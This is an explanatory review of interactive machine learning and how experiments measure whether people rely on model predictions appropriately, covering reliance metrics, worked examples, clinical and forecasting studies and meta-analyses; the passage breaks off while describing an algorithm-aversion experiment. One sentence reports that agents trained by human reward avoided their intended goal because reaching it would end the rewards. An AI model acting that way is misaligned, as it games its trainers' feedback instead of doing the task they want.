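# Interactive machine learning and human-AI collaboration: does engaging with a model improve reliance on its predictions?

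## What interactive machine learning is and how reliance is measured

In interactive machine learning, the people who use a model repeatedly give it input, see the effect and respond. More commonly, specialists build a model and hand it over to users, who decide what to do with its output. Researchers took up the interactive approach in the early 2000s, mainly so that people without technical training could build models. Its supporters have since made the larger claim that people who have corrected, tested or questioned a model will know better when to follow it and when to overrule it. Experiments testing this claim need to measure whether people follow the model at the right moments, separately from whether they use it, trust it or make better decisions, because evidence on one of these is poor evidence on the others.

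A model here is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. In a trained model, an algorithm sets the rules by working through examples, so nobody writes them by hand. People have usually attached the right answer, called a label, to each example. The properties of a case that the model takes in are called features, and the answer it returns is called a prediction. In a program that finds hands in camera images, each pixel is a case, the colours of that pixel and its neighbours are features, and the prediction is either "skin" or "background". Predictions need not concern the future, so a model that sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake ones also makes predictions.

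### From accepting a prediction to training the model

Decision support systems give a prediction or other information to a person who makes the final decision. In most of them, the user sees a prediction, perhaps with an explanation of which features counted most, and accepts or rejects it. This response doesn't change the model, so if the model makes the same mistake on a similar case, the user has to catch it again. In interactive machine learning, the user's corrections update the model. The user sees what each correction did and uses that to decide what to correct next.

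Ware and colleagues named this idea in *Interactive machine learning* (2001), which described tools that let subject experts build a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) themselves. In the standard procedure, experts prepared the data and the rest was automated. The paper usually cited, though, is *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University, which proposed a cycle of training, viewing and correcting. They built a tool called Crayons around this cycle and described it at more length in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*.

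Crayons was a program for designers of camera-based interfaces, who can easily spot a hand in a photograph but don't know how to program a computer to find it. The designer opens a photograph, paints a few strokes of "skin" on the hand and a few of "background" elsewhere, and requests a classifier. Crayons trains one on the painted pixels and shows its predictions for the whole image as a semi-transparent layer over the photograph. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labels too much of the hand as background. The designer paints more skin where it failed, and the next version finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. Another round of painting fixes that. Fails and Olsen call this process the "paint, view, correct" loop.

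The loop departed from the assumptions of machine learning research at the time, which were a small set of carefully chosen features, scarce training data, and training times that hardly mattered unless they ran to many days. Crayons had about 175 features per pixel, of which any one problem would need three to fifteen, and a designer could label 100,000 pixels in a session by painting on them. The new classifier had to be ready within one to three seconds, or the designer would lose track of the task. Fails and Olsen ruled out neural networks as too slow to train and chose decision trees, which discard irrelevant features during training. They also gave up the standard goal of performing well on new data, because a Crayons user who spots a mistake can paint over it. They wanted a classifier that quickly reflected the designer's labels instead. This trade-off suits a hand tracker, whose errors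 show on the screen at once, much better than a medical prediction, whose errors may not show for months.

Most later work uses the definition in *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey of how people behave with interactive machine learning systems. The survey characterises interactive machine learning by model updates that are "rapid, focused, and incremental". Rapid means the model updates immediately after the user's input, focused means only one aspect of it changes, and incremental means the change is small. Together these properties let users connect an action with its effect. For contrast, the survey describes a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The specialists met the biochemists to hear what was wrong with a grouping, such as two proteins that did not belong together or a cluster that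 was too small, then adjusted the settings and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. The specialists eventually became so frustrated that they wrote algorithms that let people look through many alternative groupings in one sitting.

The definition is broad. Amershi and colleagues count film and shopping recommendations as interactive machine learning, since a user who dislikes an item changes what the system offers next. They also stress that users and systems influence each other. Students who used the Wekinator, a system for building musical instruments out of gestures, learned to give it cleaner examples, and some changed what they were trying to build to fit what the system could learn. A professional cellist who trained it to recognise her bowing discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. This mutual influence is attractive, but it makes experiments harder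 to interpret, because an improvement in results after an hour of interaction could come from the model, the user or both.

### Active learning and the user as a source of labels

Not every exchange between a person and a learning system gives the person much say. In active learning, the algorithm picks the cases that a person should label. The motive is economy: labels take time and money, so it makes sense to spend them where the model stands to gain most. A common rule for picking is uncertainty sampling, which selects the case

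x* = argmaxₓ [ 1 − maxᵧ P(y | x) ]

Here x is an unlabelled case, y is a possible label, and P(y | x) is the model's probability that x has label y. The inner maximum is the probability of the most probable label, so the expression in brackets is the model's estimate of the chance that this label is wrong. Suppose a spam filter gives one email a 0.95 probability of being spam and another a 0.55 probability. Their scores are 0.05 and 0.45, so the program requests a label for the second email. After the person labels it, the program retrains the model and ranks the unlabelled cases again.

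The rule gives a low score to cases on which the model is confident but wrong, so the user may never see them. These are the mistakes a user most needs to know about when deciding whether to rely on the model.

Active learning also assumes that the labeller is what the literature calls an oracle, someone who answers any question correctly, in any order, for as long as the questions keep coming. In a 2010 study by Cakmak and colleagues, described by Amershi and colleagues, people taught a robot by example, and the robot learned faster when it chose the examples. But the people found the stream of questions annoying and one-sided. Some reported that they had let their brains switch off or had lost track of what they were teaching, and their mental model of the robot (their beliefs about how it worked and where it failed) got worse. A procedure can therefore improve a model while leaving its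 user with a poorer understanding of it.

People who train a simulated agent by reward and punishment give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone showed that this imbalance leads many agents to avoid the goal their trainer intended, because reaching it would end the rewards.

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, a survey, classifies these methods by who controls the learning. The system is in control in active learning, users and the system work more closely together in interactive machine learning, and human experts direct the learning in machine teaching. Reliance depends more on what the user does and whether the model changes as a result.

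| Form of engagement | What the user does | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the output | Alters the prediction before acting on it, for example by lowering a forecast | No, only the final answer does |
| Correct errors | Marks a wrong prediction and supplies the right answer | Yes, if the system retrains on the correction |
| Correct reasons | Points out which features should or should not have counted | Yes, if training takes the feedback into account |
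| Edit the model or its data | Changes a rule, a weight or the training examples | Yes |
| Vary the inputs | Changes a feature of the case and watches whether the prediction moves | No |
| Ask questions | Asks, often in ordinary language, about a prediction or the model | No, in the usual arrangement |

The 2014 definition strictly covers only the forms in which the model updates. The others belong to the same inquiry because the user still does more than accept or reject predictions. They are also useful for comparison, because when the model stays fixed, any improvement in decisions must come from what the person did with it. When the model updates, decisions may improve simply because the predictions did, without the user getting better at judging when to doubt them.

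### Trust, uptake and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Most of this research borrows its definition from work on automation, where trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Uptake is whether a person chooses to use the model at all. The best-known failure of uptake is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than the person does. Reliance is what a person does with the model's advice after receiving it, which researchers measure by observing behaviour.

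The three do not always occur together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but relies on the adviser's recommendation because it still looks like the best option available. Someone may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice.

An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the system's explanations scored higher on the scale, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence scored lower. A trust score is therefore only a partial guide to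 how much people rely on a system, and it cannot show whether they followed it when they should have.

Calibrated reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Applying these terms requires knowing the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, which makes the terms hard to apply there.

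### Two measures of calibrated reliance

To measure calibrated reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have participants answer alone, see the model's prediction, and then answer again. The procedure comes from older psychological research on how people take advice from one another. They argue that just counting how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice confuses influence with coincidence. If a doctor has already reached the correct diagnosis and the model agrees, the doctor's final answer matches the advice, but the advice didn't influence it. Recording the first answer lets the researchers set aside every case in which the user and the model agreed from the start. Two measures cover the remaining disagreements.

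Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which an initially wrong user switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which an initially wrong user receives right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which an initially right user resists wrong advice ÷ all cases in which an initially right user receives wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. A user who scored 1 on both would be perfectly calibrated. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical limit because some of a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

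In a hypothetical example, a user decides 100 cases with a model's help. In 30 cases the user is initially wrong and the model is right, and in 10 the reverse is true. In the other 60 they agree, and the user keeps the shared answer. Somebody then redesigns the interface.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong, model right (30 cases): user switches | 24 (RAIR 0.8) | 27 (RAIR 0.9) |
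| User right, model wrong (10 cases): user resists | 4 (RSR 0.4) | 2 (RSR 0.2) |
| Correct decisions in these 40 cases | 28 | 29 |

The new interface gains three correct decisions and loses two, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. But over-reliance gets worse, with the user now accepting wrong advice eight times out of the ten it is given, up from six. A study that reported only accuracy would make the new interface look like a success. The old interface was better if accepting wrong advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

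A user who copied the model every time would have got 30 of the 40 cases right, more than with either interface. Schemmer and colleagues' condition for the pair to beat the model alone is that RSR times the number of cases where only the user starts out right must exceed (1 − RAIR) times the number where only the model is right. The first quantity is 4 and the second is 6 with the old interface, and they are 2 and 3 with the new one, so neither interface meets the condition. The redesign raised accuracy by bringing the user closer to copying the model. Schemmer and colleagues offer this condition as the test for complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either alone, but the pair must also beat the person working alone, which it does easily here.

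*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade in the same direction as the one in the invented example. People whose explanations included examples had a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than people who saw only which features had influenced the prediction. Their RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The intervals are very wide and the two comparison groups differ, so the size of the trade is unknown.

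Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures in an experiment that had somewhat better results. They recruited 200 people online and asked them to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's prediction, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The model was right about 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them enough wrong advice to study. Highlighting raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05), while RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.69, a difference easily explained by chance. They conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance and did not simply make people more compliant. That conclusion is a little generous, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.03 and the study could easily have missed a modest fall in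 RSR. Neither group was reliably more accurate with the model than without it.

Trust scores on the questionnaire hardly differed between the groups, at 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it on a seven-point scale. The questionnaire alone would therefore have shown no effect.

The overall rate of appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of adding explanations to advice from a system that uses several types of input. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down by input. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice was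 no different for right advice than for wrong. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that participants had learned to distinguish between the two.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the two-step procedure changes the task by asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. This may anchor people to their first answer, and there is evidence that it lowers over-reliance by itself. The researchers suspect that it contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment. In many workplaces the prediction is on the screen from the start, and reliance there may be quite different.

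### Reliance as a decision problem

A deeper objection is to the use of hindsight. Suppose nothing about the 40 disagreements in the example indicates which ten the model got wrong. The model is right in three out of four, so a sensible user follows it every time. That user's RSR is zero, the worst possible score for over-reliance, even though no other policy would have done better on average.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their alternative on this distinction between a bad decision and a bad outcome. They define the reliance level as the probability that the final decision matches the model's recommendation, given that the model and the person disagree:

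γ = Pr( final decision = model's recommendation | model's recommendation ≠ person's own )

They then compare a person's level of reliance with the level a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. The person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower. Over-reliance describes a person's policy across cases, so no single case counts as over-reliance.

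A person can have the right overall level and still follow the model on the wrong cases, so the framework goes on to compare scores. The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the model or always following the person. The benchmark, R, is the score of the rational decision-maker who picks the better adviser case by case. Between them lies the most that collaboration could add, Δ. A further quantity, Rᵐ, is the best score that anyone could get while following the model exactly as often as the real person did, and B is the real person's score. The shortfall then splits in two:

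reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong places.

The invented example shows the difference if we now assume that the cases contain enough information to tell good advice from bad. Among the 40 disagreements, always following the model gives a baseline of 30 correct answers. The benchmark is 40, so Δ is 10. With the old interface, the user followed the model 30 times, which is the ideal number. Reliance loss is therefore zero, and the whole shortfall of 12 correct answers is discrimination loss, or 1.2 when divided by Δ. With the new interface, the user follows the model 35 times and so can get at most 35 answers right. That is 5 below the benchmark, so reliance loss is 0.5. The user actually gets 29 right, 6 fewer than that maximum, so discrimination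 loss is 0.6. The total loss falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

These figures also show that discrimination loss can fall without the user getting better at telling right advice from wrong. With the old interface, the user switched to right advice 80% of the time and to wrong advice 60% of the time, a gap of 20 points. With the new interface, the rates are 90% and 80%, a gap of 10, yet the loss has halved. It fell because a user who follows nearly all advice has few opportunities left to choose badly. Guo and colleagues concede that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. It is safer to read the two losses together with RAIR and RSR than to replace those measures with them.

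Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, which put complementary performance practically out of reach. Bansal and colleagues gave people answering law-school admission questions a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no improvement, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the model more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the model's answers on the wrong questions. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting whether a defendant would be re-arrested, people who answered before seeing the model's output came closer to the right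 level of reliance but were slightly worse at distinguishing when to rely on the model.

The result for the law-school questions bears most directly on interactive machine learning. If people struggle to tell a model's good answers from its bad ones, they need to know where it fails, and interacting with the model is a plausible way to find out. Telling them how accurate the model is might be enough if the problem were instead how much they rely on it overall.

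Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark mostly by treating the observed data as the full truth. This assumes the rational decision-maker knows things no real person could, so it exaggerates the room for improvement. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more conservative method. The framework also assumes that users choose either the model's answer or their own, so it does not cover someone who changes a forecast from 100 to 90.

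### What researchers have measured so far

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured it by behaviour, and only 22 of the 729 search results qualified. Ten of these papers assessed only whether users' final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two assessed whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

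Rates of over-reliance from different papers are comparable only if the papers count in the same way. Suppose that in 15 of the 60 agreements in the example, the user and the model were both wrong, and the user kept the shared answer. The simple count treats all 15 as over-reliance, so the rate with the old interface is 21 of 25 cases of wrong advice, or 84%. Schemmer and colleagues leave those 15 cases out and get 6 of 10, or 60%, for the same behaviour.

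Raees and Papangelis also report that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated system with no real model behind it. Most measured reliance in isolated interactions, so there is little evidence on how it develops as a person gets to know a system. This literature therefore provides only weak support for claims about doctors or judges who work with the same model for months.

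The most important gap here is that few researchers have studied reliance where users can contest or change the advice. The standard measures suit that situation badly because they treat the model's predictions as fixed. Suppose the user of the old interface can correct the model, and does so on the four mistakes they had been catching anyway. The user and the model now agree on those four cases, so the cases are no longer counted. The user still accepts the wrong advice in the remaining six, so RSR falls from 0.4 to zero, although the model has improved and every final decision is the same. An experiment in which the model changes therefore has to report the model's accuracy before and after, and to test users' reliance on the same set of predictions in each condition.

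## Why engaged users are thought to matter in high-stakes decisions

In hospitals, courts and child welfare offices, people already see a model's prediction when they make decisions, and a wrong decision can do serious harm. Supporters of interactive machine learning want these people to do more than accept or reject the prediction. They argue that experts have information missing from the data, that models fail when conditions change, that a prediction alone gives people nothing to check, and that people accountable for a decision should be able to contest and change the system's output. These arguments rest on different premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

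### What experts know and the data omit

A patient comes to an emergency room with acute bleeding in the gut. Staff record nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and signs of heart or liver disease, and a formula converts them into the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a whole number from 0 to 23. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will need treatment or die, and US and international guidelines classify patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. Suppose this patient scores 1 but mentions taking a blood thinner, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The formula leaves out blood thinners, and the patient's record may not list them. The physician therefore admits the patient, and a specialist later decides whether to intervene to stop the bleeding.

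In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) give the blood thinner as an example and test whether physicians use such information. They studied 3,617 patients with this kind of bleeding at three hospitals and compared the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score. A patient counted as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

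| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share admitted among those who needed it | Share sent home among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

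The score is more accurate than the physicians at every threshold except the lowest. But accuracy gives equal weight to a needless admission and a missed bleed, and the most accurate rule would send home 27% of the patients who needed admission.

Alur and colleagues then paired patients whose nine recorded characteristics were identical, so no algorithm limited to those nine could tell them apart. In 44 of 1,000 pairs, only one patient needed admission and the physicians had admitted only one. They had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44. The physicians were evidently using information that the score lacks, even though the score was arguably the better predictor.

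This is good evidence that experts have extra information, but they can act on it by overruling the score. The case for interaction also requires that experts combine their information with a prediction better when they know what the prediction already includes. For example, a physician who raises the estimated risk because a patient takes a blood thinner counts the drug twice if the model has already included it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why radiologists, on average, gained nothing from AI predictions. It reports that they gave the AI too little weight and treated its signal as independent of their own.

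### When conditions change

A model's accuracy can drop when new cases differ from those it learned from. According to *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (Tsiakas and Murray-Rust, 2024), the reasons for involving users include making sure that models work correctly and adapting them to particular tasks. The hope is that people who see the cases every day will notice a change before there is enough new data to measure it.

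This drop in accuracy is easy to produce. For an experiment in *Raising the Stakes*, described below, Johnson (2026) trained a model to diagnose an invented disease from computer-generated images. The model was right on 90% of test images that resembled its training data, but only 69% of images in which body positions varied more widely.

It is much less certain whether users notice such a drop and respond well to it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues tested people working with AI on three tasks, using cases unlike the training data, and that the teams did no better than the AI alone. When a model does worse, users have more errors to correct, but the unfamiliar cases may be just as hard for them.

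### How an accurate prediction can mislead

When a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live, the best treatment may depend on how the patients in its training data were treated. If they received little treatment, heavy treatment might help, but if they received the heaviest treatment available, palliative care may be kinder. The doctor cannot tell which case applies from the prediction alone.

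In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) turn this example into a mathematical model of a perfectly rational decision-maker. In the first step, the decision-maker treats the prediction as evidence about the patients in the training data and updates their beliefs about how those patients were treated and how well the treatment works. In the second, they use these beliefs to estimate what treatment would do for the new patient, and then choose. The framework covers models that predict outcomes the decision-maker can still influence and that do not take the treatment as an input.

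In the simulated world, survival follows a simple rule, apart from some random variation:

months of survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + E × dose

E is the number of months gained per unit of dose, and its true value is 1. Past patients received one unit for every eight kilograms of body weight, plus two more on average. An 80-kilogram patient therefore received about 12 units and lived about 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. A model trained on these patients predicts the same survival for a new patient of that weight. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units, and will give the larger dose only if they expect it to add more than five months, though it would actually add ten.

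Suppose the doctor is right about E but wrongly believes that past patients of this weight received 30 units. A simplified calculation shows what happens:

1. Without a prediction, the doctor expects ten extra months from the larger dose and gives it. The patient lives 24 months.
2. With the model, the doctor expects a prediction of 12 − 8 + 30 = 34 months and sees 16.
3. The doctor is confident about the past doses, so concludes that the treatment must be weaker than it seemed. Solving 16 = 4 + 30E gives E = 0.4.
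4. The larger dose now seems to add only four months, which is below the threshold. The doctor gives 10 units, and the patient lives 14 months.

The prediction was accurate and the doctor reasoned correctly from it, yet the patient lost ten months as a result. In the full simulations, the decision-maker is uncertain about several quantities at once and spreads any revision across them, but Nyberg and colleagues found the same kind of harm when they made a single belief wrong. It takes a large error to cause this harm. In the simplified case, the decision changes only if the doctor believes that past doses were more than twice their actual level. But when the decision-maker was wrong only about the strength of the treatment, seeing the prediction largely corrected the mistake and led to better choices.

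Nyberg and colleagues recommend full documentation and training for users, and they simulate only one prediction at a time, but their equations suggest how interaction could help. Suppose the misled doctor changes the patient's weight to 90 kilograms and looks at the new prediction. If E were 0.4, the prediction would fall by half a month. But it rises by a quarter of a month, which fits only if E is 1. The doctor can then work out that the past dose was 12 units. This works because the doctor knows every other number in the equations, which no real doctor does.

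### Who answers for the decision

Someone who signs a hospital discharge or sets bail has to answer for it. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust describe human oversight as a way for people to keep their agency and accountability by taking part in the decision. They also discuss contestable AI, meaning systems that let people challenge a decision, whether they make it or are affected by it. The European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight of high-risk systems. Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, want to go further by letting users adapt a system's inner workings and even help design them.

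This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, because a defendant may have a right to challenge a risk score whether or not such challenges improve the scores on average. But the argument assumes that the person in charge has real control. A judge who is free to change a score but can't tell when it is wrong will take the blame for errors without being able to prevent many of them.

### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

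Much of the case for engaged users rests on the assumption that people who take a decision seriously will examine the model's advice more critically. Johnson expected this too, and preregistered the hypotheses. In the experiment, online participants had to diagnose "Osteocuboid Degeneration", an invented bone disease, in pictures of block-shaped creatures. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. After a tutorial and some practice, participants diagnosed 40 creatures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with a model's recommendations, 28 of which were right and 12 wrong.

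Johnson randomly assigned participants to low or raised stakes, and 52 remained after exclusions. The low-stakes group (24 people) read that the disease was mild and that they would start to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group (28 people) read that the disease was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

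With the model's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group, a medium-sized difference, but was no more accurate. It also gave the wrong answer more often when the model was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR), which leaves out cases participants had already got wrong without the model, had a median of 0.33 with raised stakes and 0.42 with low stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Median trust was 3.38 in both groups.

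Johnson reports that when stakes were low, taking one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds of resisting wrong advice by about 3.1. Raised stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, which brings it to almost exactly 1, or no effect. Extra time therefore stopped helping, but there is little sign that it did harm. Johnson concludes that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

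The groups also rated the importance of the diagnosis about equally, so the manipulation may have changed participants' incentives more than their sense of responsibility. The participants were lay people who could only accept or reject the advice. The experiment gives reason not to assume that effort produces good judgement, but it doesn't test what people do when they can question or correct a model.

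### Do people and AI do better together?

The best-known summary of the evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It is now mostly of historical interest, because the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and few of the systems they tested were generative. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23.

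The shortfall depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lost 0.54. One set of experiments included in the analysis shows both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate models:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
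| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They found no significant benefit from showing explanations or the AI's confidence.

Even the original shortfall varied over time. *Confirmation bias* notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The same team has since built a self-updating successor, in which AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, combinations fell short of the better of the person or the AI by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. The gap therefore persists with generative AI, although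 the uncertainty ranges for 2024 and 2026 overlap too much to tell whether it has grown.

Some details did change from the earlier analysis. Explanations are now associated with larger gains over people working alone, and human-AI combinations do better when people and AI handle different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, because they did not correct for multiple comparisons and the experiments differ in many other ways.

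Neither analysis separates systems that users can correct or question from those that only give advice. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that complementarity requires an active exchange of information, which may lead to an answer that neither the person nor the AI started with. Accepting or rejecting advice involves very little exchange of this kind.

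### When the model is better than the user

One objection to involving users is that they can only make predictions worse when the model is more accurate than they are. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, researchers have repeatedly found that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts do. In the more recent example of the hotel reviews, giving people the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

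A user who is less accurate than a model can still improve decisions if the user is right on some cases the model gets wrong and doesn't overrule it at random. Suppose a model is right on 80 cases out of 100 and a user on 60. If the model also gets all of the user's 60 right, the user has nothing to add. If the user is right on 15 of the model's 20 mistakes, choosing the better answer each time would get 95 right, but the user would need some way of recognizing those 15 cases.

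Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show how much depends on shared mistakes when nobody knows exactly how good the AI is. They ask when a person can be sure of gaining by giving the AI's estimate some weight, rather than ignoring it. In their basic model, the condition is

γ < δ × h

where γ is the most that the person's errors and the AI's errors might vary together, δ is the least that the AI's estimates might vary with the truth, and h is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to cancel out, any guaranteed link between the AI and the truth is enough. If δ is 0.5 and h is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. For a better expert, with an h of 0.1, it must be below 0.05. When errors overlap, then, the people who can safely gain from the AI are mainly those who are bad at the task.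 Byun and Wilder compare the pair with the person alone, whereas the objection compares it with the model alone, but shared errors limit the gain in both cases.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and models may also share sources and assumptions. Byun and Wilder tried prompts that told the model to reason differently from people, but only one made the correlation negative, and only on one of the two datasets.

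The emergency room is a more promising case, because the physicians have information that the score lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use it. The method sorts patients into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict who will do badly. It then checks whether, within each group, the physicians' past decisions correlate with what happened to the patients. It uses the physician's decision to adjust the prediction only in groups where they do.

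Suppose 100 patients look alike to the algorithm, and 50 of them need admission. The algorithm's best prediction for each is a probability of 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A physician admits 50 of them, of whom 35 need it. Predicting 0.7 for the patients the physician admits and 0.3 for the rest lowers the error to 0.21. The physician is right about only 70% of these patients and could be less accurate than the algorithm across all patients, but the physician's decisions still improve the algorithm's predictions for this group. Alur and colleagues prove that the method guarantees such a gain wherever physicians' decisions correlate with outcomes, up to a small error from sorting patients imperfectly. Sorting the bleeding patients into seven groups was enough to show that physicians added information beyond the score and a class of simple decision trees.

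So a user who is less accurate than a model can still improve it. In this method, though, a rule learned from past outcomes determines when the user's judgement is used. The result supports letting users add information to a system much more than it supports letting them overrule the system whenever they like.

### More proposals than experiments

By 2024, researchers had tested little of this with interactive systems. Raees and colleagues found 54 studies in which users interacted with AI deliberately and could do more than read an explanation. Of these, 23 (43%) presented a working system, 10 had only a prototype, and the other 21 were theoretical. Even the studies with working systems did not necessarily run controlled experiments on whether those systems helped anyone make better decisions.

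Only three of the 54 studies let users modify the system beyond giving it feedback. Arguments for interaction often cite medicine and the law, but Raees and colleagues counted only four studies in high-impact areas such as medicine. Education and leisure were much more common. One study addressed the risk of reoffending, but its participants were recruited online and were not judges.

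## Adjusting a forecast

The simplest way to engage with a model is to change its answer before acting on it. For example, a planner sees a sales forecast of 100 units, thinks it is too high and enters 90, which leaves the model unchanged. Researchers first studied this kind of control as a way to get people to use a model at all, and it works well for that. Fewer studies have looked at whether people adjust the right forecasts, and they have found that people do this poorly.

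### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term algorithm aversion and ran five experiments on why people turn down a model that predicts better than a human forecaster. Participants saw forecasts by a model, a person, both or neither, and then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Most of those who knew nothing about the model's performance were willing to use it. Those who had seen its forecasts were much less willing, even if they had just seen it beat the person. Dietvorst et al. attribute this to people losing confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake.

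Almost every useful model makes mistakes that its users can see, so this is a serious obstacle. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) guessed that people would accept an imperfect model if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. They knew from earlier research that such adjustments often make forecasts worse, but they bet that a slightly worse model forecast would still beat people's own forecasts. *Management Science* published the paper in 2018 with three main experiments, and the figures here come from that version unless stated otherwise.

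In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardized maths test. A forecast of 70 meant that the student had done better than 70% of test-takers. Participants had nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants read that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus, up to $5. Three of the four groups had to decide at the start, once for all 20 students, whether to use the model or rely entirely on their own forecasts.

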